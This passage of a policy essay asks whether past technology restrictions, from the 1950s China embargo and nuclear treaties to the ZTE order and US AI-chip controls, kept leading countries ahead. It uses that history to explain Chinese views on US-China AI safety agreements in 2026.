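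Xue was a little more practical, proposing that countries recognise one another's safety tests, that the major powers discuss the most sensitive subjects privately, and that technical bodies handle the rest.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

By then China and the United States had begun to do some of this. They agreed in May to hold official talks on AI and held them in mid-September. Later that month they agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The agreement came less than two weeks after the Chinese press had denounced Amodei's essay, so the charge of a Cold War playbook did not prevent a modest agreement.

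On 19 November, Xi and President Donald Trump met in Shenzhen. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said that they had also discussed superintelligence and that both were very interested in it, but he did not define the term.

It is unclear how much Trump and Xi agreed on. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) highlighted their disagreement the same day. The US government later said that both leaders believed humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. This position broadens a principle that Xi and President Joe Biden accepted for nuclear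 weapons in November 2024.

Nothing the two governments have announced would limit the size or ability of the models either country trains, so China has not yet had to decide whether it would accept a limit that applied equally to both. The United States tightened its controls on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting.

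## Whether past restrictions kept the leaders ahead

In the nine episodes from the 1950s embargo to the ZTE order, the countries that already had the technology nearly always controlled the rules. They gave themselves better legal rights less often, and the restrictions slowed latecomers only partly or briefly. The table marks each episode for three kinds of entrenchment, which are legal (unequal rights), material (latecomers slowed) and procedural (control of the rules).

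| Episode | Legal | Material | Procedural |
|---|---|---|---|
| China embargo, 1950s | No: it bound only the sellers | Partly: most goods came through the Soviet bloc, at extra cost | Yes: CoCom's members wrote the lists |
| PTBT, 1963 | No: the same ban for every member | No: China stayed out and kept testing | Yes: each of the three founders can veto changes |
| NPT, 1968 | Yes: five states may join without giving up the bomb | Partly: it probably slowed others, but not China | Yes: each of the five can veto changes |
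| CTBT, 1996 | No: the same ban for every member | Partly: it froze the gap in test data, but not the size of arsenals | Partly: China negotiated throughout but lost several main demands |
| Sanctions and Wassenaar, from 1989 | No: they bound only the sellers | Partly: most Western arms sales stopped, but chip equipment kept arriving | Yes: China has no vote on the lists |
| MTCR, from 1987 | Partly: American sanctions largely spare exports that members authorise | Partly: China lost satellite launches but kept its own missiles | Yes: members did not admit China |
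| Search of the Yinhe, 1993 | No: the United States had no right to board the ship | No: China lost time and money, but no technology | Partly: Washington kept its evidence secret, but needed China's consent to search |
| NSG and India, from 1974 | Yes: recognised nuclear powers need not open all their sites | Partly: India had trouble importing fuel until 2008 | Yes: China can veto India's entry |
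| ZTE order, 2018 | No: it punished one company for breaking its settlement | Partly: it stopped ZTE, but only for three months | Yes: Washington alone imposed and lifted the ban |

Some of these marks are debatable. The PTBT would have slowed China if China had signed it, and someone looking only at ZTE's first month would mark the material effect "yes".

Leading countries can decide among themselves what a rule says and who belongs, but its practical effect depends on people who had no part in writing it, such as rival suppliers, smugglers and the target's own engineers. The ZTE order worked so quickly because the company could not redesign its products before it ran out of American parts, though it might have done so given a few years.

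The two clear cases of unequal legal rights are the NPT and the NSG, and China is on the privileged side of both.

### How insiders looked after themselves

Some solid evidence still supports Chinese suspicion. The NPT has exempted the same five states from its main prohibition for more than half a century. Groups that did not include China wrote the rules for missiles and chipmaking equipment. Members could change inconvenient rules for themselves or their partners, as the NSG did for India and the United States did for its own drones.

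Such bargains were normal in the MTCR, according to Karp's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, a review of the regime's first 25 years. Brazil joined in 1995 after winning American technical help for its space rockets. South Korea joined in 2001 after being assured that it could continue with smaller missiles and larger space launchers. Karp considers these deals the basis of the regime's success, and thinks the members missed an opportunity in 2004 by not making one with China. He blames an American veto, but the Arms Control Association found that other members had doubts too. China also had a much worse record of missile exports than Brazil, so the fact that they were treated differently doesn't prove bias.

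### What the embargoes failed to prevent

China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966 and put a satellite into orbit in 1970, all under a total American trade embargo. The embargo did not stop these programmes, though it may have delayed them. China also had Soviet help until 1960, and *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) lists it among the countries whose nuclear programmes benefited from foreign trade in nuclear technology.

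Several restrictions also faded because the countries imposing them wanted to trade. Japan's trade with China grew from $4.4 million in 1952 to $454 million in 1965, ChinaTalk reports, while the American embargo was still in force. By 1985, 95 percent of the licence applications the United States sent to CoCom concerned China. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of what CoCom's history implies for controls on China, gives a recent example. In April 2025 the United States restricted sales to China of chip-design software and of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. It reversed both decisions by August, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese minerals.

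The Soviet Union is a better test of CoCom than China, because CoCom never treated it as generously as it treated China in the 1980s. The Soviet Union stayed behind in most advanced technology. In 1978 the official who had run the Pentagon's export controls estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet spying and smuggling had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Both figures came from the department that most wanted strict controls, and they supported its case that controls worked and should be tightened.

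*Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes the Soviet lag mainly to central planning. Soviet factories obtained a lot of Western equipment but struggled to use it, let alone improve on it. Managers at one chemical plant made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three anticlockwise turns. Marks gives export controls much more credit for the West's victory, observing that Russia after 1989 resembled America in the early 1950s. But central planning might have produced the same result without any embargo.

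### Studies of nuclear and missile controls

Measuring the effect of a restriction requires knowing what would have happened without it. Even for nuclear weapons, the best-studied case, the effect is uncertain. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 statistical studies. Six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

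It is hard to tell whether a treaty restrained its members, mainly because governments choose whether to join. A country that never wanted a bomb signs readily, and its restraint then seems to count in the treaty's favour. Another country may want a bomb but sign under pressure, then find that inspectors make a secret programme too risky. The treaty changed only the second country's behaviour, but the two look identical in the data, and both governments will say they never wanted a bomb.

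Fuhrmann and Lupu, whose 2016 study CSIS considers the most advanced, tried to solve this by estimating how likely each country was to join the NPT in a given year, then comparing members with non-members that had been similarly likely to join. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 1.14 percent for members and 6.65 percent for non-members. This method cannot fully account for ambitions that governments hide. But hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result, so the treaty probably did restrain some members.

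Gheorghe argues that when many countries compete to sell nuclear technology, a buyer can play them off against each other and demand weaker safeguards, and that the great powers can prevent this if they cooperate. Gheorghe counts seven new nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 1974, two from 1975 to 1990, and no net increase from 1991 to 2014, because one country acquired the bomb and another gave it up. The slowdown after the NSG was founded in the mid-1970s is consistent with this argument, but the numbers are small and other policies changed at the same time. In a set of book reviews published by ISSF, MacDonald points out that the United States also began using nuclear sanctions then, which makes it difficult to separate the effects.

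Those sanctions may have worked better than they appear to. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that they have deterred countries from starting programmes, though they have failed to stop programmes already under way. Governments that depend on American trade or protection expect sanctions and so do not start. Only isolated governments go ahead, and sanctions then fail against them, so most of the visible cases are failures.

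This helps to explain why China's history is a poor guide to the general effects of technology denial. By the time China was building its bomb, Washington had already cut off all trade and had little left to threaten. The Chinese programme is famous partly because it succeeded. Fewer people remember the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes, which Miller also studied and which ended without a bomb, and programmes that governments decided not to start are not remembered at all. People who judge denial only by the countries that overcame it will therefore conclude that it never works.

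Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, is much more pessimistic about supply controls. Kemp studied the history of centrifuges, which enrich uranium, in twenty countries. The basic design dates from the 1960s, and Kemp concludes that nearly any state could now build it without foreign help or controlled imports. Foreign designs can even slow a country down. Pakistan took six years to complete its version of a stolen European centrifuge, while simpler home-grown machines took an average of two. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, cites this estimate and explains that the stolen plans were incomplete and that Pakistani industry could not make many of the parts.

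If Kemp is right, most countries without nuclear weapons lack them more because they don't want them than because they can't build them. Export controls would then deserve less credit for limiting the spread of these weapons. The same isn't necessarily true of the NPT or the threat of sanctions, because they can change what governments want.

The research on missiles is less statistical but equally divided. Karp reports that about a dozen countries were considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s, but only four were in 2012. Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, also thinks the spread of missiles has been limited "to a remarkable degree". But another article from the Arms Control Association calls the MTCR's achievements "minimal at best and dubious at worst", and describes its technology embargo as only a contributing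 factor even in the best cases. Karp concedes that the end of the Cold War helped, and that the MTCR's founders wrote its rules so that they didn't cover Soviet Scud missiles, which had already spread too widely.

Karp and Mistry disagree less about determined states. Karp says the regime slowed them but could not halt them, and Mistry concludes in *Beyond the MTCR* that it cannot ultimately prevent a state from developing missiles. China in the 1960s was an extremely determined state.

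### Whether denial speeds up substitution

Chinese writers often say that blockades make their targets stronger. The evidence on Chinese companies is mixed. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025) finds that American sanctions reduced the number and quality of patents at the companies they targeted, mainly because those companies worked less with inventors in the United States. Companies that already had many patents, or worked in fields closer to the American frontier, lost less. *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* (Blanding and Wen, 2026) describes research by Wen suggesting that cutting off access to technology can instead spur the breakthroughs it is supposed to prevent.

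Both findings can be true. A ban may hurt the company it names while helping a Chinese supplier, because cautious customers can no longer buy from a foreign one.

Some of the progress that people credit to sanctions would have happened anyway. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) traces the scientific research behind Chinese patents and finds that China's share of that research rose from 1 percent in 2000 to 26 percent in 2025, passing the American share in 2021. The rise was well under way before the sanctions on ZTE in 2018 and the chip controls in 2022, so they cannot explain it.

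A country that restricts a technology can also lose some of its lead by slowing its own progress. Crosignani, Silva and colleagues find in a working paper that export controls impose significant costs on the American companies that make the protected technology. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and investor calls at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries, and found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation. The companies may so far have absorbed their losses without cutting research.

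### Chip controls since 2022

The American controls of October 2022 are the largest current attempt to keep technology from another country. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, they were meant to deny China high-end chips for AI and supercomputers, the tools for designing and making such chips, and the parts it would need to build those tools itself.

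The controls have had their clearest effect on computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, would produce 800,000 of them in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and 4 million in 2027. Even then, the combined computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's output in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that Huawei does not plan to match Nvidia's H200, released in late 2024, until the end of 2027.

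CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* gives a projection that domestic companies would have 50 percent of China's AI chip market in 2026. Chinese companies can reach that share and still make only a small fraction of the world's AI chips, because foreign rivals cannot freely supply the Chinese market. The controls have given Huawei customers, but it lacks the machines to make enough chips for all of them.

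The United States has also changed its policy several times. On 13 January 2026 it moved H200 sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that sales up to the permitted maximum would increase China's total processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected level for 2026. If American policy can increase China's processing power that much, the controls must be limiting it considerably.

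Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than China under two policies. Under the looser one, Chinese companies could rent American chips through American cloud providers. Under the stricter one, Washington would stop H200 sales, smuggling and unregulated renting.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
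|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Under the stricter policy, the American lead in 2030 depends more on how fast Chinese chipmaking grows than on anything the US government does. But the policy may itself affect that growth. If strict controls make Chinese chipmaking grow quickly and looser ones would leave it growing slowly, the United States ends up with the same fivefold lead either way. Strict controls would still give it a larger lead in 2027, which could be decisive if AI can soon build its own successors, but would matter much less if progress is gradual.

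The controls have had less visible effect on AI models. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) rates a group of countries it calls the G7+ as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing, but at parity with China in AI models. A rating this broad could still miss a lag of some months between the best models.

China reached that position partly with foreign chips. Chinese companies stockpiled Nvidia chips before each new rule, bought smuggled ones and rented others in data centres abroad, a practice the United States restricted only in November 2026. They also linked large numbers of weaker chips together. One expert quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now* thought a Chinese company might need 3,000 Nvidia H800s, a version made for the Chinese market, to do the work of 1,000 H100s. Better training methods also helped, and copying from American models may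 have too. China's success with models is therefore evidence that companies could get around the controls and that engineering can compensate for scarce chips, but it is not evidence that China can do without foreign chips.

Chinese chipmaking has advanced too. Using older lithography machines, SMIC has made 7-nanometre and even 5-nanometre chips, though with a higher defect rate than its Taiwanese competitor TSMC. *Hard Then, Harder Now* suggests that the controls may be accelerating Chinese innovation. Its examples show that China kept advancing under the controls, but cannot show that it did so faster than it would have with free access to the best machines. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found Chinese hardware catching up on several measures but still facing major bottlenecks.

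Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. This fits both the chip evidence and the older cases. The conclusion should reassure Chinese analysts who fear permanent exclusion, though a delay of several years still gives them good reason to object to the controls.

### Memory or present interest

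Chinese analysts may expect AI restrictions to keep the leaders ahead because they remember earlier restrictions, or simply because China is behind in chips. Both explanations predicted the same complaints while China was a target. Once China gains a privileged position under unequal rules, its government should still distrust them if it is acting on memory, but start to defend them if it is acting on self-interest.

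| China's position | Memory predicts | Interest predicts | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered nuclear status by the NPT in 1968 | It refuses an unequal treaty | It joins | It stayed out for 24 years |
| Inside the NPT since 1992 | It keeps attacking the unequal rights | It defends them | It urges outsiders to join without the bomb, but still asks the largest powers to disarm first |
| Inside the NSG since 2004 | It wants the club open to outsiders | It keeps rivals out | It blocks India |
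| Ahead in rare earths and solar power in the 2020s | It avoids technology denial | It uses its advantage | It restricts exports while condemning other countries' controls at the UN |

In most of these cases, China's interests explain its behavior better than resentment of unequal treaties does. The main exception is its long refusal to join the NPT, which that resentment may explain, though the quarrel with Moscow may too.

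A more cynical version of the memory explanation is that China learned from its exclusion that whoever writes the rules wins, and has acted on that lesson ever since. This would explain the veto on India and the rare earth controls. But it would also explain almost anything else China might do with power, so it is very hard to test.

Mexico's ambassador at the test ban talks and the American writer Karpf were both suspicious of those in the lead, though neither shared China's history. Chinese analysts also have a current reason for suspicion. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many American advocates of strict controls want China slowed down in parallel with the United States.

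China's memory of past restrictions probably has more influence on what it asks for. If China worried only about falling behind, it would want generous limits on AI and access to chips, but it also wants to take part in making the rules.

A Chinese lead in frontier AI would be a better test than any past case of whether China opposes restrictions out of self-interest or because of its memory of earlier ones. If Chinese laboratories moved clearly ahead and Beijing then supported a cap on AI models that exempted existing ones, self-interest would be the better explanation. If Beijing still refused because the rule was unequal, memory would deserve more weight.
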